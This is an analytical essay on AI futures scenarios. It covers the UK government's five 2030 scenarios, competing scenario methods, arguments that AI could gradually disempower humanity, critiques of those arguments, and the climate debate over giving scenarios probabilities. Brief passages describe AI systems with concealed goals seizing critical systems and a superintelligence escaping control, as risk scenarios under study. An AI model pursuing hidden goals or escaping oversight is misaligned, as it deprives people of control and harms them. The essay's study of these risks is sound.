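For the update, the Government Office for Science kept most of the critical uncertainties but split one of them. The 2023 set had treated AI's effect on jobs as part of how widely people use AI. After comments from peer reviewers, the office gave labour displacement its own axis, making six. The split helps because firms that give most office work to software may either keep or dismiss their clerks, as the clerk table shows. The office also moved constraints on AI development, such as limited computing power, to the capability axis.

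Each axis now runs from 1 to 5, but neither end is absolute. A score of 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a score of 5 for security still allows some malicious use. The office revised the evidence behind the axes through desk research, workshops and peer review, and rewrote all the scenarios.

Six axes with five points each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, too many to consider individually. They contain only 375 pairs of values, so checking each pair would still be feasible. But the reduction from 32 to 13 to 5 was part of the 2023 work. The office says it developed the new scenarios from research and expert input, then tested them in workshops and peer review.

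| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Organisations limit AI's autonomy, job losses stay within certain roles, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, and misuse generally outpaces defences |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and the economy booms |
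| Transformation Economy | The same | AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries neglect safety in an arms race, and AI systems with concealed goals gain control over critical systems |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 3 for how widely AI is distributed and Open Frontier scores 5. The office added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. It resembles the bottom left cell of the clerk table, while Transformation Economy resembles the bottom right.

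### No British policy, and no single winner

The scenarios leave out any policy response by the UK government because the office wants departments to use them to test policies. That would be harder if each scenario already contained a response. For example, a department can add a retraining programme to Transformation Economy and ask how many displaced workers it would help.

This makes the scenarios unrealistic in one respect, since the Government Office for Science said in its earlier report that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Transformation Economy therefore doesn't show where Britain is heading, or that government action would fail. Leaving out government action matters most for slow harms, because a government has years to respond to them. The scenarios can still include other countries' policies, and in Augmented Growth allied countries agree on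 safety standards.

The scenarios are also not mutually exclusive. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of each, and says that one scenario could turn into another. The office chose not to give likelihoods, but if it had, they would not have had to add up to 100 percent. Someone looking back from 2030 may be unable to say which scenario came true.

The scenarios exclude one another as wholes, since AI progress can't both slow down and take off by 2030, but many of their events could occur in several of them. In Slow Burn, many young people come to depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and become less motivated to form human relationships. This doesn't require slow progress in AI, but a department that read only Take-Off, because it seemed the most dangerous, would not learn of the possibility.

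### Harms that cut across the axes

The office acknowledges that its critical uncertainties don't explicitly focus on AI's effects on society. It discusses some of these effects under adoption and labour displacement, and suggests that policymakers do further work on others, such as loneliness, inequality and job quality.

The axes can leave out a harm even if everyone involved considers it important. Planners choose axes that separate one scenario from another, and a harm that could develop in all of them does not help distinguish them. For example, no axis measures the loss of clerical skill, which could happen in all three scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI displaces the most junior workers or firms hire fewer of them, so fewer people learn the job. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise the work but may get out of practice. In Transformation Economy, many of the people who could do the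 work have left.

The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it admits this may not happen. This assumption makes it easier to overlook the harm that mediocre AI could do if firms adopted it widely because it was cheap. Open Frontier comes closest to this case, with low capability and moderate adoption.

Planners can correct for both problems by starting with the harm and following it through every scenario. For clerical skill, they would ask who in each scenario still learns the work, who practises it and who could take over if the software failed. The office asks departments to do something similar by considering what each scenario would mean for their own area.

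### One axis or two

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a set of scenarios organised around a single question, how fast AI will progress. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four trajectories in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They based these on published research, expert interviews, foresight methods and extrapolation from past trends, and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four.

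Nine indicators make the trajectories concrete by comparing AI with human abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. Each runs from 1 to 5, with 5 equivalent to human performance. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Each trajectory has two variants because AI can progress at different rates on different indicators. In one variant of the continued progress trajectory, AI systems remain forgetful, and in the other they work well only in digital environments.

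The OECD's range starts lower than the British one. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and included a scenario in which AI stays roughly as capable as it was then. The Government Office for Science, writing eight months later, has no such scenario, and AI writes nearly all code by 2030 even in its Slow Burn scenario. AI has improved since October 2025, so progress can no longer stall at that level, though it could still stall at a higher one.

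A single axis makes it easy to see what depends on the pace of progress, but it leaves out most of what would decide whether a slow harm occurs. With the same slowdown in progress, for example, clerks could adapt to the software or gradually lose the ability to work without it. Hobbs and colleagues discuss regulation, public opinion and the spread of AI through the economy, but mainly as things that could speed up or slow AI development.

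The most common workshop method uses two axes. Planners pick two drivers they consider important and very uncertain, cross them, and write a story for each of the four quadrants. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses the advance of AI with the development of workers' talent to get four futures for jobs in 2030. Four stories are easy to remember, and it is easy to see how they relate to one another.

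The method forces planners to leave every factor but two out of the structure. In the World Economic Forum's grid, two futures can't differ only in who owns the AI systems or in whether countries cooperate, although a writer can mention these in the text. Planners may also feel obliged to fill all four quadrants. Filling the clerk table would mean inventing a story for a cell whose conditions contradict each other.

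Grids and morphological analysis both select end states, but a gradual harm may have the same end state as a sudden one. The path to that state determines how much time people have to respond, and planners describe the path afterwards, when they write the scenario's story.

### Generating the stories by computer

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, try to generate the stories themselves systematically. Their program uses automated planning, in which software looks for sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. Polyscene has no goal and instead searches for every outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events, returning one story for each.

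An analyst first has to describe the subject in a formal language. The description lists the facts that can change, the possible events, the conditions each event requires, and what each actor wants. The analyst also chooses the drivers that distinguish one outcome from another. The program then applies five criteria:

- **Plausibility:** actors' actions serve their aims, respond to others or prepare for a later action that does, and the events connect causally.
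- **Internal consistency:** no moment in the story contains facts that can't be true together.
- **Relevance:** something that the organisation cares about ends differently from how it began.
- **Challenge:** the outcome differs from the one that the organisation expects.
- **Differentiation:** no two stories end with the same values of the drivers.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972, using events of their own. The two drivers are whether the oil exporters' cartel stays united and whether war breaks out. Under one rule, an embargo requires a united cartel, so the program rejects any story in which the cartel splits while its embargo is in force. The formal description allows 14 stories of up to three events, including one in which nothing happens. Two of the 14 meet all the criteria. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies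 Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and economic growth continues.

This notion of plausibility is narrower than Katzav's. The program can show that a story follows from the analyst's description, but not that the description is true.

To evaluate the method, Abdelwahed and colleagues set the program's starting point at 1 January 2021 and compared its stories with events up to 1 January 2026. Their first case was war among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes, and five pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three of those pairs fought during the period: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs did not fight, nor did any of the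 ten pairs that were at peace in all eight outcomes.

Random choice is a weak comparison for the program's five picks, because the program started with information about which countries were on bad terms. Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2 percent of the time. A list of the seven pairs that the program classed as tense or hostile in January 2021 would have included all three wars, with four false alarms. The program reduced the false alarms to two.

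The result is also weaker evidence than it looks because Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote the rules after the wars had happened, when they could hardly avoid knowing which wars to allow for. They used data from 2020 to set the thresholds for reading the news, which helps, but they still chose the countries and possible events with hindsight. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

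The program also got some outcomes right but the events leading to them wrong. In its story of war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia before Russia attacks. In its story of war between Iran and the United States alone, Iran strikes first, whereas in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran then retaliated. These errors wouldn't matter to a planner who wanted only a list of possible wars, but one who wanted to know what to watch for, or where to intervene, would have prepared for the wrong sequence of events.

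The second case, disruption to shipping, shows how the method can miss harm that builds up. For a European manufacturer that gets parts through the Suez Canal, the program found futures in which the canal closed, ships took another route, or both. Container lines did begin diverting ships from the Red Sea in December 2023, and in January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin stopped production at European plants because parts and materials arrived late. The program missed these stoppages because its limit was five events, and in the analyst's description a factory stops only after six (a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock).

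A limit on the number of events therefore tends to exclude gradual harms first, because each small step counts toward the limit, while a single blow may count as only one event. Raising the limit should help, but with seven events the program still found only three outcomes for Suez. The search also requires more computation as the stories get longer.

The program also can't include an event that the analyst left out. When drought reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. Polyscene could not generate this response because its description of shipping didn't include a railway.

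Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that their program can only approximate gradual change, because most quantities in it move one level at a time. They contrast it with methods that represent the world as a network of trends, each of which can strengthen or weaken others. Such a network suits gradual disruption better than a list of events, since small changes may reinforce one another.

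## How strong is the reasoning inside a scenario of gradual AI disruption?

Reinforcing feedback is a causal loop that amplifies a change, so a process can speed up without anyone intending it. For example, if firms hire fewer clerks, fewer people train for the work, and firms that can't find trained clerks buy more software. Balancing feedback counteracts a change, as when a shortage of clerks raises their pay and attracts new trainees. Two of the most detailed arguments that AI could do gradual and permanent harm depend on reinforcing feedback, and their strength depends largely on what they assume about balancing feedback.

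### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people's participation, could become permanent even if no AI system ever seizes power.

Suppose a government wants to impose an outrageous levy. It needs thousands of clerks to assess and collect it, and they can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. It also needs the taxes the clerks pay. Once software does their work and the companies that own the software pay most of the tax, the government no longer needs the clerks' labor or their taxes. The clerks can still vote, but they have lost their other means of influence.

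Written out in full, the argument has seven steps:

1. *The economy, culture and states now serve human preferences fairly well.* This is an assumption.
2. *They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people.* This is a theory of why institutions serve people. Strikes are some evidence for the second half, since they work only when an employer needs the strikers.
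3. *AI replaces human labour and thinking in all three domains.* In the economy it takes over jobs and then business decisions, in culture it produces more of what people read and watch, and in the state it runs the bureaucracy. The beginnings of this are an observation. That it will go most of the way is an assumption.
4. *As AI replaces people, both kinds of control weaken.* This follows from the theory in step 2, and there is an analogy for it. Governments that live on oil revenue need little from taxpayers, and many political scientists think this makes them less accountable, though they disagree about the size of the effect.
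5. *AI follows harmful incentives that already exist more effectively than people did.* This is theory. If a news company profits from outrage, software that is better at maximising profit will produce more outrage.
6. *The distortions in each domain reinforce those in the others.* It is an observation that money influences politics and culture, and that culture influences both in return. That these influences will mostly amplify the harm, when they could also correct it, is an assumption.
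7. *People lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible.* This is an assumption about how the earlier steps end.

In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a self-described newcomer to AI safety challenges the first step. The writer argues that Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how they know that institutions serve people fairly well, and also objects that they weaken this claim in a footnote. The essay cites a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost.

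This objection doesn't defeat the argument, which requires only that people have some influence left to lose. But the finding changes which part of step 2 matters. If votes count for little, any good behaviour by governments must depend more on their need for workers and taxpayers, which is the need AI threatens most directly. The essay's author also worries that weak institutions would let dependence on AI grow faster. That would speed up the process, though people who start with little influence also have less to lose.

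### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt event, such as the escape of a superintelligent machine, ruins humanity's future.

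She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. These figures are assumptions made for the story, not estimates. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. After years of deepfakes, people trust nobody and can't cooperate to restore order. Governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

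Her argument has five steps:

1. *Many different AI systems cause local disruptions.* This rests partly on observation. Kasirzadeh cites the use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece, and an experiment in which a company examined whether drug-discovery software could help to create poisons related to the nerve agent VX.
2. *The disruptions spread to connected parts of society.* This rests on network theory and on analogies, such as the failure of one power station that brings down much of a grid.
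3. *Disruptions of different kinds amplify one another.* The thought experiment illustrates this step but is not evidence for it, so the step is an assumption.
4. *Society becomes less able to correct itself.* This too is an assumption.
5. *A modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.* Kasirzadeh compares this to tipping points in the climate and to glass that shatters under increasing pressure. The analogies make a sudden change easier to imagine, but that nobody could repair the damage is an assumption.

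Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but poor evidence that the damage would be irreversible. Most economies recovered within a few years, and the connections that spread the virus also helped distribute vaccines.

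In Kasirzadeh's thought experiment, AI does harm mainly when people misuse it or it fails. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can do harm by working well, because institutions hand over more work to software they can rely on. More reliable AI would therefore make Kasirzadeh's story less plausible, and it could make the argument of Kulveit and colleagues more plausible.

### What the two papers claim

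Kulveit and colleagues conclude cautiously that the process "could lead to" an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. They also hedge the middle of the argument, writing that AI "can" weaken human control, that it "may" amplify existing problems, and that these "may" reinforce one another. The title states more firmly that humanity "faces existential risk". This doesn't contradict the abstract, since people can face a risk that will probably never materialise, but it is easy to read as a stronger claim.

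Some commentators make a stronger claim. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the "baseline scenario" if AI becomes superintelligent and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. This is a conditional forecast, so evidence that the process is improbable even under those conditions would count against it, but not against Kulveit and colleagues, who claim only that the process could happen.

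Kasirzadeh concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and asks for computer simulations to substantiate it further. This comparison would hold even if both hypotheses were far-fetched, so a reader who finds the decisive hypothesis absurd learns little from it about the accumulative one. She gives no dates or probabilities, and notes that the time axis in her diagram of the two hypotheses is only illustrative.

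In Betz's terms, both outcomes are possibilities that nobody has verified or falsified.

The well-supported early steps of a scenario should not lend credibility to the later ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and argue that each link in a causal chain needs its own support. They analyze possible AI catastrophes, which they say readers should not confuse with established forecasts. In their chain for permanent disempowerment, people transfer important authority to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, and finally every realistic way of restoring it disappears. Transferring authority doesn't establish that the final stage will follow, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the software, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

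Both arguments are weakest at the last step. There is evidence that AI takes over work and that people misuse it, but both arguments assume that people would then be unable to reverse the harm. The conclusion that the harm would be permanent, and not only serious, depends on this assumption.

### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences gives the fullest criticism of that assumption in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that both papers treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. He makes three charges.

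One objection is that all the feedback in both accounts is reinforcing. A change in the economy makes politics worse, which in turn makes the economy worse, and nothing slows the process down. Jedlička finds it implausible that societies would fail to reflect on what was happening and change course.

He also objects that both papers neglect collective resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI companies and people who have lost work or autonomy to AI.

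The last criticism is that both papers assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a longer tradition of protecting workers. In China, the Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. Jedlička therefore expects countries to follow different paths, which makes "global and permanent" disempowerment harder to reach.

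Jedlička's historical cases are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that past recoveries may give false comfort because we live in a society that survived. He doesn't give a full procedure for building better scenarios or specify the conditions under which resistance would succeed.

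In several places, Jedlička reads the two scenarios as forecasts. He writes that gaps of this kind make "their forecasts rather unlikely", that Kasirzadeh's account "predicts" an accumulation of harms, and that the "probability of realisation" of the two accounts appears limited. He also says they are unlikely to unfold exactly as suggested, which is true of almost any detailed story about the future. These objections are about how likely the scenarios are, so they don't refute a claim that something could happen.

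The papers' wording may have encouraged people to read them as forecasts. Jedlička quotes Kulveit and colleagues as writing of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", which sounds like a description of where the world is heading. A version of his criticism applies even if the papers aren't read as forecasts. If a causal step holds only when nobody resists effectively, the scenario is less plausible until someone explains why resistance would fail.

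### What the two papers can reply

Kasirzadeh's paper includes some balancing feedback, so Jedlička's charge that its feedback is exclusively reinforcing is too strong. The line for the accumulative hypothesis in Kasirzadeh's diagram zigzags, and she explains that the dips represent possible local recoveries. Her fourth step, in which society becomes less able to correct itself, implies that it could correct itself before. She also says it is an open question how to recognise the point where balancing feedback can no longer contain the process.

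But when people in her account resist, they fail or make matters worse. Citizens oppose surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Governments consider a universal basic income, but political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes keep it from working. Each failure is believable, but she simply assumes it. A writer who assumed a few successes could reach a much happier 2040 from the same beginning. Jedlička is right that the paper doesn't explain why the failures should outnumber the successes.

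Her scenario also includes differences between countries. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and one centred on China, and smaller countries must join one of them or risk economic isolation. This answers part of Jedlička's third charge, since different systems can make the world less stable, but it doesn't show that every system would reach the same outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their argument already addresses balancing feedback, meaning responses that counteract a change, as when voters remove a government that harms them or customers abandon a bad product. They claim that these checks weaken as institutions come to need people less. People might still resist, but the argument requires only that their resistance would no longer work once AI had taken over enough of the work.

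Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution. They could support this by pointing out that revolts often succeed when soldiers and police refuse to act against the crowd, and that machines might not refuse. But this explains only why a revolt could fail late in the scenario, once machines have replaced soldiers and police. Earlier, while governments still depend on human soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, people have time to pass laws or build institutions that protect their influence.

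*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to explain why they might not use that time. Its author, Subramanyam Sahoo, argues that once AI systems allocate resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions remove it to save money. In the Forum essay's summary, people then lose the ability to do the work, which makes it ever harder for them to contest the institutions' decisions. This is the clerks' loss of skill applied to government. The mechanism could weaken resistance, but it doesn't support Sahoo's statement that contestation becomes impossible, because an institution that cuts deliberation to save money could restore it after an expensive mistake.

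Competition could also keep people from slowing the process down. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's actual use of AI chatbots, describes a case in which teams of people and AI produce work that reflects human values less well but still outcompete people working alone. Countries may face similar pressure. A country can keep people in charge of more decisions than its rivals do only if it can withstand being less efficient than they are, or if keeping people in charge turns out to be more efficient.

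### A small model of resistance

An invented model shows how much depends on balancing feedback. Let *A* be the share of social functions, such as paying benefits or setting prices, that run without people. It changes at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*) − *cA*

The first term represents reinforcing feedback, with strength *k*. As more functions run without people, the remaining ones become easier to automate, until few are left. The second term represents people taking functions back at a rate *c*, for example through strikes, laws or a preference for dealing with a human.

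*A* stops changing when the two terms are equal. Dividing both by *A* gives *k*(1 − *A*) = *c*, so *A* settles at 1 − *c*/*k*. If *c* is at least as large as *k*, *A* falls towards zero. The table uses *k* = 0.3 a year and starts with 5 percent of functions running without people.

| Resistance *c* (a year) | *A* after 10 years | *A* after 20 years | Where *A* settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1 |
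| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The reinforcing mechanism is the same in all three rows, but people end up with no functions in one society and five-sixths of them in another, so the mechanism alone doesn't determine the outcome. If a scenario writer leaves out the second term, *A* ends at 1 for every positive value of *k*, and a smaller *k* only delays this. Evidence that the reinforcing mechanism is real, or even strong, can't make up for the missing term.

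The model doesn't show that resistance would be enough. With *c* = 0.1, people resist every year and still lose two-thirds of the functions. If better AI doubled *k* to 0.6, a society with *c* = 0.25 would end up losing 58% of the functions instead of 17%, even though its people resisted as hard as before.

Differences between countries matter for the same reason. Suppose the world has two countries of equal size, one with *c* = 0.1 and the other with *c* = 0.25. The global share settles at 0.42, which describes neither country. If the second country loses so much business to the first that it relaxes its laws, its *c* falls and the two become more alike. We can't use the model to predict whether that would happen.

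So far, *c* has stayed constant, but the dispute between Jedlička and the two papers is partly about how it changes. If people lose the means to resist as institutions stop needing them, *c* should fall as *A* rises. If people resist more when they see more of their society run without them, *c* should rise with *A*. The next table compares these cases, again with *k* = 0.3 and a starting value of 5 percent.

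| How people resist | *c* | *A* after 10 years | *A* after 50 years | Where *A* settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Less as *A* rises | 0.25(1 − *A*) | 0.08 | 0.39 | 1 |
| More as *A* rises | 0.25*A* | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If resistance fades in this way, the rate simplifies to 0.05*A*(1 − *A*), which is positive until *A* reaches 1. Resistance that would have held *A* at 0.17 if it had stayed steady now only slows the process, and *A* takes about 59 years to reach one-half. Showing that people resist is therefore not enough to answer Kulveit and colleagues, who can agree but reply that the resistance will fade. But they need evidence that it would fade, since in the third row people keep nearly half the functions even though resistance starts very low.

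Early levels of automation are a poor guide to where these societies end up. After ten years, the society heading for complete automation has automated only 8 percent of its functions, about the same as the society that will stop at 17 percent. The society where resistance grows has automated 37 percent and looks much worse than either at that point.

Fading resistance also clarifies what "effectively irreversible" means. Suppose *A* has reached 0.9 and people then resist twice as hard, so that 0.25 becomes 0.5. The share begins to fall by 42 percentage points a year if resistance doesn't depend on *A*, but by less than 2 points a year if resistance fades as *A* rises. In the second case, people can still recover, but they would have to keep up the effort for decades. A permanent loss would require something more, such as a government that could prevent any increase in resistance.

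Even *A* = 1 would not necessarily mean that people had lost their influence. Automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators without taking power from callers, and a benefits system could run without clerks while voters still decided who got what. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists, among the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues, distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence and finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised. It also calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Working out where a real society would settle requires knowing *k*, *c* and how *c* changes as *A* rises, and nobody has yet defined human influence precisely enough to measure them.

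## Should a scenario carry a probability?

Kasirzadeh gives no probability for her scenario. Nobody can yet measure how strongly people would resist automation, so any figure would be a personal judgement. A government might still want one, because a harm with a 40 percent chance deserves a larger budget than the same harm at 1 percent. Climate researchers argued in 2001 over whether scenarios should carry probabilities, and the later history of one emissions scenario offers some evidence for both sides.

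### The 2001 exchange

In 2000, the IPCC published its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES), with 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakićenović and colleagues, 2004) reports that the SRES team used six computer models and argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios. Climate models then projected warming of about 1.5 to 6 degrees Celsius between 1990 and 2100. An engineer planning a sea wall had no guidance on which end of that range to expect.

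Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected to emissions scenarios without probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001). He argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is, and made the case at greater length in *Climate Change* (2006). Risk is probability multiplied by consequences, so a politician who has to weigh the climate against housing or clean water needs to know both. A ten-kilometre asteroid would be a catastrophe, but governments don't make it their main concern because the odds are about one in 100 million a year. Schneider warned that if scientists refuse to give odds for emissions, politicians will have to guess what the scientists think.

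Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on SRES, answered in *Nature* that July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), which held that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely. Three years later, Lempert, Nakićenović and colleagues developed the case, arguing that experts' probabilities may describe the world badly and lead governments to spend money in the wrong places. Politicians also tend to trust the experts whose numbers suit their own values, and readers mistake a number that summarises someone's assumptions for a fact about the world.

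Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities for some quantities, such as how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Researchers can estimate that by comparing models with temperature records that go back to 1856. They have no such record for the economy and technology of 2100, and the forces that drive emissions change over time and depend on one another. Lempert and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the available policies and looking for ones that do reasonably well in many different futures. Their objection to assigning probabilities is stronger for slow social harms than for the climate, because physics governs so little of the process.

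Schneider had heard colleagues say that a social future is unknowable, but he thought low-confidence probabilities were better than none. He asked his lecture audiences to compare two SRES storylines, neither of which includes a climate policy. In A1FI, the world grows rich on fossil fuels, while in B1 it becomes cleaner and more equal. He presented the choice as one between personal gain and egalitarian sharing. Of the thousands who raised their hands, no more than half a dozen thought B1 more probable.

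This is weak evidence about emissions. A1FI requires people to burn a great deal of coal, oil and gas. Greed alone doesn't guarantee that, since selfish people will buy solar panels if they are cheaper. The audiences were probably right that greed is common, but Schneider had worded a question about energy as one about human nature.

The SRES declined to give odds for its scenarios, but climate modellers who needed probabilities in 2001 treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weighting favours the futures for which the scenario writers happened to produce the most versions. If a team writes five versions of a high-emission world and one of a low-emission world, the high-emission world gets five times the weight.

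The IPCC (2007) described both positions and did not choose between them. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, found that the two sides often had different things in mind. It explains that experts can readily assign a probability to a range of one or two quantities, such as emissions between two levels in 2050. A rich narrative has no clear boundaries, so nobody can tell which futures would fit it. Schneider accepted part of this, writing that any single scenario strictly has zero probability because it is one narrow line among so many outcomes, but he wanted odds for whole storylines.

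### How a high-end scenario became "business as usual"

The IPCC's next major set of scenarios included RCP8.5. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other factors would trap in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, traces how scientists used it. Climate models need so much computing power that researchers can run only a few pathways, and they wanted four that would lead to clearly different amounts of warming. RCP8.5 was the highest, with heating around the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Its developers wrote that they attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of the four.

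The 90th percentile here means that about nine in ten of the no-policy scenarios modellers had published were lower. It isn't a probability, since modellers may publish an extreme scenario because it is interesting.

Many researchers nevertheless came to treat RCP8.5 as the expected result of doing nothing. It was the only one of the four without climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show what climate policy could prevent tended to use it. Keywan Riahi and colleagues had also described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one at the high end of the business-as-usual scenarios. Hundreds of papers called it simply "business as usual". Riahi told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

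In January 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this usage in a comment in *Nature*. They argued that the label is misleading for a scenario designed to have high emissions, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021). E&E News reports in *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say* that they also worried unreasonable scenarios could make the Paris Agreement's goals look harder to reach than they are.

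Other climate scientists were less impressed. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was willing to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought this was "just not very substantive". Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, noted that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather. That misuse is a reason to word the criticism carefully, but it doesn't make RCP8.5 any more likely.

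Researchers had better reasons to keep using the scenario. Strong warming stands out from natural variation in a simulation, which makes its effects easier to study. The climate could also add to the heating, for example if thawing tundra released methane. When researchers gave climate models the emissions behind RCP8.5 and had the models calculate the concentrations, the heating in 2100 averaged about 8.75 watts, not 8.5. Some defenders added that total emissions had so far stayed close to RCP8.5, though critics replied that two lower pathways matched near-term totals much better. All the pathways start from the same present, so a few years of agreement are weak evidence about 2100.

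None of these reasons supports calling RCP8.5 the expected outcome. The first would hold even if its emissions were impossible.

### Would a number have helped?

The history of RCP8.5 partly confirms Schneider's warning. Its developers did not assign it a likelihood, and readers supplied their own. But the developers had also published a chart showing how high RCP8.5 was compared with existing scenarios, and that information was lost as other researchers adopted the scenario. A probability in the original paper could have been lost in the same way.

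It also isn't clear what probability RCP8.5 should have carried. Hausfather reports a survey in which energy experts gave it a 5 percent chance among possible futures without climate policy, and a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that estimated a 35 percent chance of exceeding it by the end of the century. If the second figure allows for climate policy, the disagreement is larger than it looks, because policy should make such high emissions less likely.

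Any probability given for RCP8.5 would also have needed updating. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the RCPs, told Hausfather that RCP8.5 had probably become less likely since it was developed between 2008 and 2011. Several countries and companies had adopted climate policies, and solar and wind power had become cheaper much faster than expected. A probability therefore needs a date, especially if other researchers will keep using the scenario for a decade.

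RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, has similar heating but makes different assumptions about population and economic growth. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares such pathways with emissions from models that produce probabilities. The study used five sets of simulations from four models and found SSP5-8.5 unlikely for the second half of the century.

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) presents the newest set of scenarios for climate models. The highest of its seven scenarios has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5. The paper says the old high emission levels "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Pielke, who writes the newsletter The Honest Broker, notes that the new high scenario is meant for exploration, not as a reference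 for what happens without policy.

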